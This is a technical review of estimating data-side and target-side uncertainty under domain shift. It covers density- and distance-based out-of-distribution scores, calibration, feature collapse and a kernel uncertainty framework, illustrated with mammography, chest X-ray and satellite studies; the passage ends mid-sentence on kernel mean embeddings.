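# Data-side and target-side uncertainty under domain shift: estimating it and flagging unreliable predictions

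## Domain shift and the two sides of predictive uncertainty

Domain shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later used on. It can occur when a hospital replaces its scanner, when clouds cover the ground under a satellite, or when a statistics office hires coders with different habits. The model's accuracy often falls after such a change, while its confidence in its predictions falls less or not at all. Researchers studying predictive uncertainty therefore look for quantities that can be computed for each prediction and that rise when the prediction is unreliable. One approach estimates two such quantities: how poorly the training data cover the input, and how uncertain the predicted quantity remains once the input is known.

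A breast-screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen shows the problem. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial algorithm on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of X-ray device. The algorithm scores each examination from 0 to 100, with higher scores where cancer is more likely. With one threshold for all devices, it flagged 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens images, 90.5% on GE images and 65.7% on Philips images. The Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers and has a confidence interval of 48% to 81%. The difference is clearer in the scores, where cancers that radiologists had found at screening had a median of 28 on Philips images, compared with 75 on Siemens and 74 on GE.

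A low score normally indicates a healthy breast, but here it could also reflect an unfamiliar device, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Lowering the threshold from 23 to 16 for Philips images alone raised sensitivity on those images to 77.1%, but much of the loss remained. Blum and colleagues suspect too little training on Philips images, because a company executive told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. They also list image processing and other technical differences as possible causes.

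### What can change

Write x for the input (an image, say) and y for the target, the quantity to predict, which may be a class label or a number. The joint distribution of the two factors into

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x).

The input density p(x) describes how often different inputs occur, and the conditional distribution p(y|x) describes how likely each target is for a given input. A classifier learns to approximate p(y|x), but only from examples whose inputs are drawn from p(x). Either distribution can differ between training and deployment, and the type of shift depends on which one does.

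**Covariate shift** means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, give the example of a photographer who trains a model on animal pictures from European cities and zoos, then uses it to sort pictures from a safari. Annotators work from the picture alone and broadly agree on what each animal looks like, so the same picture would get the same label in either place. The shift would not be a problem with unlimited data, but it is one here because the model has seen few elephants and no zebras.

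**Concept shift** means that p(y|x) changes. Gruber and colleagues describe an example from survey research, where trained coders assign categories to people's short descriptions of their jobs. Experts from different institutes chose the same code for 57% of occupations, while two experts from the same institute agreed about 71% or 84% of the time, depending on the institute. The job descriptions were identical, so the gap comes from the institutes' different coding habits, and a model trained on one institute's codes does not transfer to another.

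**Label shift** uses the other factorisation, p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y). The class frequencies p(y) change, while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose some image pattern is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without. If 0.5% of the women screened have cancer, the pattern implies a 9% chance of cancer, but if 2% have it, the chance is 29%. So p(y|x) changes here too. Each class's probability scales with the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, so correcting for the shift requires only the new frequencies.

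Real shifts are seldom purely one type. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) simulated clouds and other disturbances on satellite images, and they call the result covariate shift only to the extent that the label remains recoverable. If the cloud is thick enough, nobody could identify the land cover from the image. When a chest X-ray model moves between hospitals, both the images and the labelling practice may differ. Terminology also varies, and Gruber and colleagues note that "concept drift" sometimes means any change in the joint distribution, including a change in p(x) alone.

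### Four inputs

The training data for a two-class problem can be drawn as two clouds of points on a sheet of paper, blue on the left and orange on the right, overlapping in a band down the middle. A new input is another dot on the sheet, and the task is to predict its colour.

| Where the new input lies | Training points nearby | Data-side uncertainty | Target-side uncertainty | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
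| Deep in the blue cloud | 200, of which 198 blue | low | low | blue, very probably right |
| In the band of overlap | 200, of which 104 blue | low | high | blue, little better than a coin toss |
| In an empty corner | none | high | no local evidence | whatever the model extrapolates |
| Deep in the orange cloud, but such inputs now count as blue | 200, of which 197 orange | low | low | orange, and wrong |

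*Data-side uncertainty* arises because the training data cover the neighbourhood of x poorly, so it depends on the training density p(x). *Target-side uncertainty* is uncertainty about y once x is known, and depends on the spread of p(y|x). More training data would fill the empty corner. In the band of overlap, more data would make the 52% estimate more precise but would not raise it to 100%.

Estimates of target-side uncertainty deserve little trust in regions without training data, but most models still produce them by extrapolating from distant data. The extrapolation may be right, so high data-side uncertainty means that a prediction lacks nearby training data, not that it is necessarily wrong.

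Neither the data-side nor the target-side estimate detects an input whose correct label has changed. Both are computed from the new input and from old inputs and labels, none of which reflect the new labelling rule. Only new labels or outside knowledge can reveal the change.

### Aleatoric, epistemic, and a tangle of names

Statistics and machine learning have an older pair of terms for a similar division. Gruber and colleagues define *aleatoric* uncertainty as the variance of y given x under the true distribution, and *epistemic* uncertainty as everything else. For a Bayesian model, which keeps a whole range of plausible parameter settings θ instead of one, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write the split with the law of total variance:

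total variance = average over θ of Var(y|x, θ) + variance over θ of E[y|x, θ].

The first term is the noise that each setting predicts, and the second is the disagreement between settings. For a yes-or-no target coded as 1 or 0, if every plausible setting gives a probability of 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If half the settings give 0.1 and half give 0.9, the average prediction and the variance are the same as before, but 0.09 of the variance is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic, so the average probability alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

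Target-side uncertainty corresponds fairly closely to aleatoric uncertainty, but data-side uncertainty covers only part of epistemic uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues count four epistemic sources: variation between training runs, the finite sample, a model class that cannot represent the truth, and domain shift. For example, a straight line fitted to plentiful data from a curve is wrong in places where coverage is excellent, so the error is epistemic but doesn't come from a shortage of data. Their definition also treats a changed label rule as epistemic. They say that the gap between the old and new p(y|x) is typically unobservable, and that whether an uncertainty estimate rises in response depends on the method.

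Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention that depends on the model class and the features. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give an example in which two classes overlap when plotted on a single feature, so aleatoric uncertainty is high. A second feature separates the classes but scatters the same points over a plane with large empty areas, which raises epistemic uncertainty. Adding a feature can thus shift an input's uncertainty from aleatoric to epistemic. Gruber and colleagues go further and deny that the two parts always add up to the total uncertainty.

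"Data-side" and "target-side" are descriptive labels adopted here, not standard terms, and two collisions with the literature are worth knowing about.

The first concerns the term "data uncertainty". In *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) use it for aleatoric uncertainty, such as measurement noise and ambiguous samples, and place poor coverage by the training set under "model uncertainty". A reader who equates their data uncertainty with the data side will therefore reverse the two sides. Fakour and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include data quality and distribution shift. They also report that some authors add a third category, "distributional uncertainty", for uncertainty caused by a shift, while others treat the shift as a source of uncertainty rather than a kind. Gruber and colleagues reject simply equating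 data uncertainty with aleatoric uncertainty.

The term "target" also has conflicting meanings. In much of the literature, the source domain supplies the training data and the target domain is where the model is deployed. *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift* (2020) describes covariate shift as a difference between the source and target distributions of inputs, with p(y|x) equal in both. *Guided Uncertainty-Aware Robust Domain Transfer* (2026) uses "target-side" for a contribution to the variance from unlabelled inputs in the deployment population. This is nearly the opposite of its meaning in this report, where the target is always y.

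### Kernels, bandwidths and feature spaces

To say that training data lie "near" an input, a method needs a measure of nearness. A *kernel* is a function k(x, x') that scores the similarity of two points, usually falling as the distance between them grows. The common Gaussian kernel is

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2h²),

where the double bars denote distance and h is the *bandwidth*, the scale on which similarity fades. Two identical points score 1. Points one bandwidth apart score 0.61, and points three bandwidths apart score 0.01. Summing the scores between a new input and all the training inputs gives a soft count of its neighbours, the starting point for many density estimators.

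The bandwidth h determines which training points count as neighbours. At a distance of 1, a training point scores 0.61 if h is 1 but only 0.0003 if h is 0.25. Every new input looks isolated if h is very small, and none does if h is very large. Kernels are appealing because they work locally, one input at a time. *A Kernel Framework to Quantify a Model's Local Predictive Uncertainty* (2021) reports that this kind of local approach detected a model's errors on distorted test data much better than the methods it was compared with.

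Distances between raw inputs are often useless. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel value but not the content. Most methods therefore pass the image through a trained network and measure distance in *feature space*, between the vectors that the network's later layers compute. Those layers tend to place images of the same class close together, but they also discard information that did not help with the training task, and sometimes that information is what distinguishes a new input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that only a few feature dimensions are useful for detecting foreign inputs, and that a model typically cannot identify those dimensions without having seen such inputs.

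### How researchers score an uncertainty estimate

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution. Tests of OOD detection mix such inputs with normal ones and check whether the uncertainty score separates them. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC also measures error detection when wrong predictions take the place of OOD inputs. For diagnostic models, it compares diseased patients with healthy ones and is usually called AUC. Interpreting an AUROC therefore requires knowing which cases counted as positive.

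AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system must use one. *FPR@95* is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. At an FPR@95 of 30%, a system that rejects 5% of normal inputs still accepts 30% of OOD inputs.

*Calibration* concerns whether the confidence values themselves match accuracy, so 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. Because it is an average, it can be low even for an uninformative model. Lehmann and colleagues point out that a predictor that outputs the overall class frequencies for every input can be calibrated without indicating where it will be wrong. They therefore also report proper scores, which are losses whose expected value is lowest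 when the model predicts the true distribution, and compute them for each prediction.

Under domain shift, a low average calibration error can hide confident mistakes. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on one American chest X-ray dataset, CheXpert, and tested them on another, MIMIC-CXR. AUC fell by 7 to 13 points. For one network's predictions of collapsed lung, the calibration error on the new data was only 0.022, but mean confidence on its wrong predictions was 0.83. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors, since one in ten of its predictions at 90% confidence should be wrong. Zhang and colleagues then recalibrated the networks with temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's scores by one factor, fitted here on the original dataset. On the new data, this barely changed the calibration error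 and, more worryingly, raised confidence on wrong predictions in all four combinations of network and disease.

### Three questions that look like one

Whether an input comes from another distribution, whether the model is uncertain about it, and whether the prediction is wrong are three separate questions. The answer to any one can be yes while the answer to another is no, but papers and products easily conflate them.

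Inputs can shift without much harm to a model's ability to rank cases. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of Google's mammography system on British images from around 2016, then ran the system silently at 12 London sites in 2023. AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, but the system at first recalled 11 to 12% of women, more than twice the rate of the human first readers. A detector that flagged a change in distribution would have been correct, but the team fixed the problem by resetting the threshold, without replacing the model.

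Conversely, performance can drop sharply even when the measured shift is small. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, trained models to find dividing cells in breast tumour slides digitised on four scanners. Models trained and tested on the same scanner reached an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.683, while models trained on a single other scanner reached 0.325. A standard measure of the distance between the image sets did not reflect this drop. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) still found scanner bias in the large pretrained networks that have since become common.

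A model's stated uncertainty is a poor guide to where an input came from or whether the prediction is correct. Fakour and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a cactus and returns 15% for one animal and 85% for the other. Its probabilities must sum to 1 over those two classes, so it cannot return "neither". In Lehmann and colleagues' satellite tests, mean accuracy fell to 0.15 under the heaviest cloud, but a rule that withheld low-confidence predictions still let through nearly all the predictions made under those conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues more generally that many detectors measure whether an input produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction, then report the result as if it showed where the input came from.

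Training that makes a network better at detecting foreign inputs can make it worse at detecting its own mistakes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on everyday photographs twice, once normally and once with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another. The CutMix version was better at recognising handwritten digits as foreign but worse at separating its own mistakes from its correct predictions on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues therefore use two scores, each with its own threshold, one for whether the input belongs and one for whether to trust the label.

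*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which deals with pretrained models for tabular data, similarly separates two signals for whole batches of inputs. One grows whenever the features shift, whether or not the shift reduces accuracy. The other is the drop in the model's mean confidence. The paper proves that this drop tracks the loss of accuracy under assumptions that include confidence in the shifted region matching how often predictions there are right. The result depends heavily on that assumption. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, with clean images of unseen subtypes within known classes, matching the two for accuracy lost. Corruption lowered mean confidence by 17.3 points and unseen subtypes by only 9.9, so a monitor that estimates accuracy loss from confidence would underestimate the effect of unseen subtypes, whose images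 look normal.

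## Data-side uncertainty: how well the training data cover an input

One way to measure how well the training data cover an input is to estimate the training density p(x) there. A low density means few training examples lie nearby. It does not prove that the distribution has shifted, because rare inputs from the training distribution also have low density.

### Kernel density estimation

A kernel density estimate places a smooth bump on every training point and averages the bumps. For N training points xᵢ in d dimensions and a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth h, it is

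p̂(x) = [1 / (N (2π)^(d/2) h^d)] × Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²).

The sum is the soft count of neighbours from the previous section, and the factor in front rescales it so that the density integrates to 1.

Suppose the training points are the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The estimated density depends on the bandwidth as follows:

| Bandwidth h | At 1, a training point | At 0.5, between two training points | At 4, away from all three |
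|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.532 | 0.144 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.278 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.098 | 0.097 | 0.075 |

With the narrow bandwidth, a point halfway between two training points has about a quarter of the density at a training point, so it looks unfamiliar. With the wide bandwidth, even the distant point has three-quarters of the density at a training point. Only the middle row matches the intuition that 0.5 is familiar and 4 is not.

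Silverman's rule, a common default, sets the bandwidth h from the spread of the data and the sample size, assuming that the density is roughly normal. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, instead use cross-validation to choose the h that gives the best classification accuracy. The bandwidth that predicts labels best may not estimate the density best. They also sum over only the nearest neighbours of x, because distant points contribute almost nothing. This makes the method practical for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

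### The cost of dimension

The bandwidth trades off two kinds of error. A wide kernel blurs the density, which for a smooth density causes a bias proportional to h² and a squared bias proportional to h⁴. A narrow kernel averages over few points. The number of training points within a distance h of x is proportional to N h^d, so the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/(N h^d). The total squared error therefore has the form

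a h⁴ + b / (N h^d),

where a and b depend on the density and the kernel. The best h shrinks as N^(−1/(4+d)), and the squared error then falls as N^(−4/(4+d)). Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data in one dimension and about 3,200 times as much in ten.

Bernard Silverman's textbook *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (1986) gives the sample sizes needed to estimate a standard normal density at its centre with a relative mean squared error below 0.1, using the best possible bandwidth.

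| Dimensions | Sample size needed (Silverman) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 4 | 223 |
| 6 | 2,790 |
| 8 | 43,700 |
| 10 | 842,000 |

Even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 dimensions, and distances become less informative as the number of dimensions increases. In 1,000 dimensions, two random points from a standard normal distribution lie about 45 apart, and nearly all pairs lie between 42 and 48 apart, so a point's nearest neighbours are barely closer than the rest.

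This is a second reason to work in feature space, besides the poor match between pixel distance and content. Features help because those of real images occupy only a small part of the feature space. Having fewer numbers does not by itself explain the gain, since a feature vector often has several hundred or a thousand entries, far beyond the end of Silverman's table. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) compressed the features from intermediate layers of four networks, and the accuracy of a classifier that picks the nearest class average fell by at most one percentage point. A detector also has an easier task than Silverman's, because it only needs to rank inputs by familiarity, not estimate the density itself.

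### Assumptions that replace data

Most methods also reduce the amount of data they need by assuming something about the shape of the training features.

| Method | Data-side score | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Average similarity to the training features | The density is smooth at the scale of the bandwidth |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the k-th closest training feature | A given distance means the same everywhere |
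| Mahalanobis distance | Scaled distance to the nearest class mean | Every class is Gaussian, with the same spread and orientation |
| DDU | Density under one Gaussian per class | Every class is Gaussian, with its own spread and orientation |
| DUQ | Distance to the nearest learned class centre | Training can gather each class around one centre |
| SNGP and DUE | Variance of a Gaussian-process output layer | Feature distance shows how far knowledge of one point carries over to another |

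The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a feature vector φ(x) lies from a class mean μ_c, relative to the normal variation in each direction. The score is the smallest such distance,

min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features around their class means, pooled over all classes. In a direction where features have a standard deviation of 2, a displacement of 2 adds 1 to the score. Where the standard deviation is 0.5, the same displacement adds 16.

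Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the Gaussian assumptions behind this score on networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, a SwinV2 network with 87.1% accuracy accepted 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a set of photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. A ViT network with 84.5% accuracy accepted only 31.3%. The SwinV2 features violated both assumptions, because they had much heavier tails than a Gaussian and their spread differed considerably between classes. The ViT features came close to satisfying both.

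Much of the trouble came from the length of the feature vectors. In the SwinV2 network, inputs with short feature vectors had low distances whether or not they belonged to the training distribution. Plain black or single-colour images tend to produce short vectors, so they often passed as normal. Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance. This reduced the SwinV2 figure on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 networks and five sets of foreign images, the average FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three networks did not benefit, including two ViTs whose features were already close to Gaussian.

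Gillis, Spadon and colleagues found in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) that length also distorts the scores of a different detector. Their detector measures the components of the feature vector in directions that training features hardly use. Suppose normal features lie along the first axis. A normal input at (10, 0.5) then has a larger second-axis component than a foreign input at (0.3, 0.3), even though the foreign one points 45 degrees off the first axis. Dividing by length gives 0.05 for the normal input and 0.71 for the foreign one, which ranks them correctly. On four networks, this change raised AUROC by 0.16 to 0.18 for images of unseen classes similar to the training classes. But on one of those networks, it lowered AUROC from 0.79 to 0.30 when the foreign images were photographs of house numbers. In that network the length carried the useful signal, so dividing by it is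 not a safe default.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the Gaussian assumptions but requires storing and searching all the training features. Neither method was better in every comparison. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues tested detectors on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. On out-of-distribution images similar to the training images, nearest neighbours reached an AUROC of 0.887 and Mahalanobis distance 0.820. Mahalanobis distance did better on Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet networks, where its average FPR@95 was 42.5% even without the correction for length, compared with 48.9% for nearest neighbours.

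*Deep deterministic uncertainty* (DDU) gives each class its own covariance matrix and adds up the class densities, weighted by class frequency. It measures target-side uncertainty separately, using the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities. Fitting a separate matrix for each class requires more data. With 1,024 features, each matrix has about 525,000 distinct entries and cannot be inverted without further assumptions if the class has fewer than 1,025 examples. Müller and Hein report that attempts to fit such mixtures to existing ImageNet-scale networks had not succeeded.

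A single Gaussian can also be the wrong shape for a class. Kotelevskii and colleagues trained a network on two interlocking crescents of points. With 2,000 points, DDU and their kernel method gave similar maps of uncertainty, but with 200 points, DDU's map was rough and missed the unreliable strip between the crescents. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDU, because its map showed only the density, while the kernel method's map included target-side uncertainty.

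Deterministic uncertainty quantification (*DUQ*) builds the distance into the classifier. *Uncertainty Estimation*, van Amersfoort's Oxford doctoral thesis (2022), presents DUQ and a successor, DUE. DUQ learns a centre for each class and scores an input against each centre with a Gaussian kernel. The scores need not sum to 1, so an input far from every centre can score near zero for all classes. A cat-and-dog classifier of this kind could in principle reject an image of a cactus, which an ordinary classifier must label as a cat or a dog. The centres can be hard to learn. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, could not get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and few images of each. They attribute this to noisy estimates of the centres.

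### Gaussian-process variance

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions in which the kernel k(x, x') gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. Nearby inputs have similar values, so observing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. For regression with Gaussian noise, the variance of the function at x after training is

k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k_x.

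Here k_x lists the kernel values between x and each training input, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, s² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. k(x, x) is the variance without any training data, and the second term is how much the training data reduce it.

Take a single training input at 0, a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 (usually called the length scale here) and a noise variance of 0.1. Then K is the number 1, k_x is exp(−x²/2), and the variance is 1 − exp(−x²)/1.1.

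| Distance from the training input | Variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 |

At a distance of 3, the variance is almost back to its value before training. A second observation at 0 would lower the variance there from 0.09 to 0.05.

The formula contains no training labels. Changing the observed value at 0 from 2 to 2,000 would change the predicted mean but not the variance. For a fixed kernel and fixed noise, the variance therefore depends only on where the training inputs lie, which makes it a data-side quantity. It cannot be used to detect noisy labels in one region. In practice, labels still affect the variance indirectly, since they usually help set the length scale and the noise. In a neural network, they also shape the features the kernel operates on.

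SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, replaces a network's final layer with an approximate Gaussian process and limits how far the earlier layers can stretch distances. DUE also combines a network with a Gaussian process, but its approximation summarises the training data by a set of representative points. Van Amersfoort designed it for regression as well as classification. The terminology for these methods is also inconsistent. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) uses SNGP to classify tumour slides and calls the uncertainty that SNGP estimates "data uncertainty", a term that other authors reserve for aleatoric uncertainty.

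A similar variance is available for many networks that are already trained. Bigi, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks*, derive it by asking how much the training loss would rise if the model had to give a different prediction at one input. A prediction that the model could change at little cost is uncertain. For a network whose last layer is linear, their approximation is

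variance ∝ fᵀ (FᵀF)⁻¹ f,

where f is the feature vector of the new input and the rows of F are the feature vectors of the training inputs. Again, no label appears. The expression is also closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, because it measures f against the overall spread of the training features, though from the origin instead of from a class mean. If FᵀF is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, a unit step along the first feature gives 0.01 and a unit step along the second gives 1.

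### Feature collapse

All these scores can fail when the network maps an unfamiliar input to familiar features. Jimenez and Katzfuss illustrate this *feature collapse* with a network trained on cats and dogs. Its early layers represent a mouse and a cat differently, but the difference has almost vanished by the last layer before the output, and the network confidently labels the mouse a cat. Training to separate cats from dogs does not reward features that separate cats from mice. Once the two feature vectors coincide, no density or distance computed from them can distinguish the animals.

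The usual remedy limits how far the network φ can shrink or stretch distances:

L₁‖x − x'‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x'‖.

A positive lower bound L₁ keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound L₂ stops small input changes from causing large jumps in the features. DUQ encourages these bounds with a penalty on the network's gradients, which takes a lot of computation. SNGP, DUE and DDU use *spectral normalisation*, which divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

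Spectral normalisation alone limits only how much a layer can stretch distances, so the layer could still map everything to zero. Residual connections provide a lower bound by adding a layer's input back to its output, so that the layer computes x + g(x). If g stretches distances by a factor of at most c, with c below 1, the whole layer changes them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. These factors multiply with depth. For c = 0.9 and ten layers, distances can shrink by a factor of ten billion or grow by a factor of about 600, so different inputs can still end up almost indistinguishable. The bounds also apply to distances between raw inputs, which for images are a poor measure of difference in content.

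### Tests of the remedy

Recent experiments suggest that bounding distances is often unnecessary. Jimenez and Katzfuss trained a residual network on handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, and used DDU's density to flag pictures of clothing as unlike the training data. The AUROC was 0.99 with or without spectral normalisation. But spectral normalisation made predictive entropy, the target-side score, worse at telling ambiguous digits from clear ones, lowering its AUROC from 0.97 to 0.84.

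Collapse was more visible in VGG-16, a network without residual connections, where the density reached an AUROC of 0.93. Jimenez and Katzfuss improved this to 1.0 by fitting the density to features from an earlier layer, without retraining the network. They looked for a layer where the features within each class still varied noticeably but the class averages predicted the labels well. Digits and clothing are easy to tell apart, so this result is weak evidence about harder cases.

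Gillis, Spadon and colleagues used natural images and separated the effect of smoothness from that of feature quality. On a small network with 82% accuracy, their label-free detector ranked house numbers as more normal than the training images, with an AUROC of 0.22. With a stronger network of 94% accuracy, the AUROC rose to 0.79. In a separate comparison on the small network, adding spectral normalisation and a residual connection lowered the same detector's AUROC from 0.31 to 0.20, but raised that of a detector based on disagreement between several classifiers from 0.68 to 0.74. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which tends to make them smoother, had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.62, against 0.84 for a standard network of the same design. Those networks were also less accurate, so the last comparison does not isolate smoothness.

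Müller and Hein's results also support this. They tested 44 publicly available networks without retraining them, and the best reached an average FPR@95 of 17.7% with Mahalanobis distance on normalised features. Features from large-scale training seem to keep many of the differences that the distance bounds were meant to preserve. Feature collapse is still a risk, especially in small or narrowly trained networks, but spectral normalisation is only one way to reduce it and not reliably the best.

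Postels and colleagues tested whether the scores can find the model's errors, which is a harder task. They trained networks on clean images, then applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. They also trained networks to label every pixel of simulated street scenes and changed the weather and the time of day. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones. The baselines were softmax entropy (the entropy of one ordinary network's predicted probabilities), ensembles of separately trained networks, and Monte Carlo dropout (which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off).

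| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge |
| DDU, density only | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

DDU's density was worse at detecting errors than plain softmax entropy on all three tests, and worse than chance on the driving scenes, even though such methods compete well at OOD detection. Postels and colleagues explain that features contain much information irrelevant to whether a prediction is correct. For example, a change of lighting can make an image unfamiliar without making it hard to label. SNGP, the only one of the three distance-bounding methods that derives its uncertainty from a predictive distribution, did better. These results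 show that a data-side score on its own is a poor detector of errors, but they do not refute DDU as a whole, since it also uses predictive entropy.

Stronger regularisation also did not reliably improve the scores. In a test on rotated digits, Postels and colleagues varied the strength of each method's regularisation and measured how well its uncertainty ranked predictions by correctness. For DUQ, the strength of the gradient penalty correlated negatively with ranking quality (−0.83). Only MIR showed a clear positive correlation (0.76). It prevents collapse in a different way, by training the network so that a decoder can reconstruct the input from the features.

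### A kernel density over the network's outputs

*A Kernel Framework to Quantify a Model's Local Predictive Uncertainty*, by Rishabh Singh and Jose Principe, applies the kernel density to the network's raw outputs, the per-class numbers that the softmax function converts into probabilities. If training inputs rarely produced outputs like those for the new input, the method treats the prediction as uncertain. A later version, *Quantifying Model Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation using Operators in the RKHS* (2022), estimates the density over features instead.

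The method starts with the kernel density at the new output vector u, computed from the training outputs. Write ψ(u) for its square root. The next step applies the *Laplacian* ∇², the sum of the second derivatives in all directions, which is negative at the top of a peak and positive in the tails. This gives the score

V(u) = E + (σ²/2) ∇²ψ(u) / ψ(u),

where σ is the bandwidth and the constant E makes the smallest value of V zero. The formula rearranges Schrödinger's equation from quantum mechanics, with ψ in the role of the wave function and V in the role of the potential energy. The physics is only an analogy. *Towards a Kernel based Uncertainty Decomposition Framework for Data and Models* (2020), which developed the approach earlier, describes the data points as abstract "particles" and not a physical system.

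For a single training output at 0, ψ is proportional to exp(−u²/4σ²), and the formula reduces to V = u²/8σ². V is 0 at the training output, 0.125 at a distance of one bandwidth and 1.125 at three. Here V is a quarter of the negative logarithm of the kernel score, so it ranks new outputs exactly as the density does. The Laplacian can change the ranking only where several bumps overlap, because there it depends on the density's curvature as well as its height. *A Physics inspired Functional Operator for Model Uncertainty Quantification in the RKHS* (2021) compares the Laplacian to a high-pass filter, which emphasises rapid local changes.

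The last step splits the score into a series of *modes* by applying Hermite polynomials of increasing order to ψ and putting each result through the same formula. A mode tends to spike where its polynomial is close to zero. This happens at particular values of ψ, so different modes mark different levels of the density. Singh and Principe show this for the values of a sine wave, which cluster near −1 and 1. The low-order modes peak close to the two clusters, and the high-order modes peak further out in the tails. With bandwidths of 0.15 and 0.3, some middle modes also mark the sparse region around 0. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the two clusters merge and no mode marks that region, so the modes depend on the bandwidth as much as any kernel density does. In the experiments, the uncertainty score is the average of four modes.

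Singh and Principe tested the kernel score on handwritten digits, handwritten Japanese characters and CIFAR-10, with two different networks for CIFAR-10. They rotated, brightened, sheared or zoomed the test images at several intensities, then measured how well each method detected wrong predictions. The comparison included ensembles of ten networks, dropout, and variational inference, which learns a distribution over the weights. The kernel score had the highest average AUROC in 14 of the 16 combinations of network and corruption. With the better CIFAR-10 network, it reached 0.68 under rotation (0.63 for the best competitor), 0.80 under brightening (0.75), 0.72 under shear (0.65) and 0.67 under zoom (0.63). The ensemble had a higher AUROC on brightened digits, 0.91 compared with 0.85. On rotated Japanese characters, the kernel score was barely better than chance, at 0.57.

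These gains are fairly consistent, but the comparison used a limited set of baselines that left out softmax entropy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours. More importantly, the results tables omit the plain kernel density of the outputs, so they do not show whether the Laplacian and the modes add anything to it. Beating the dropout scores is also weak evidence for one of the CIFAR-10 networks, because that network was right on only 51.5% of clean images and its dropout scores were worse than chance under all four corruptions.

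The framework also comes with a theoretical claim, that its density estimate converges at a rate "independent of data dimensionality". This seems to contradict Silverman's table. It is true of a different quantity, the *kernel mean embedding*, which represents a distribution by the function

μ(x) = average of k(x, X) over random draws X from the distribution.

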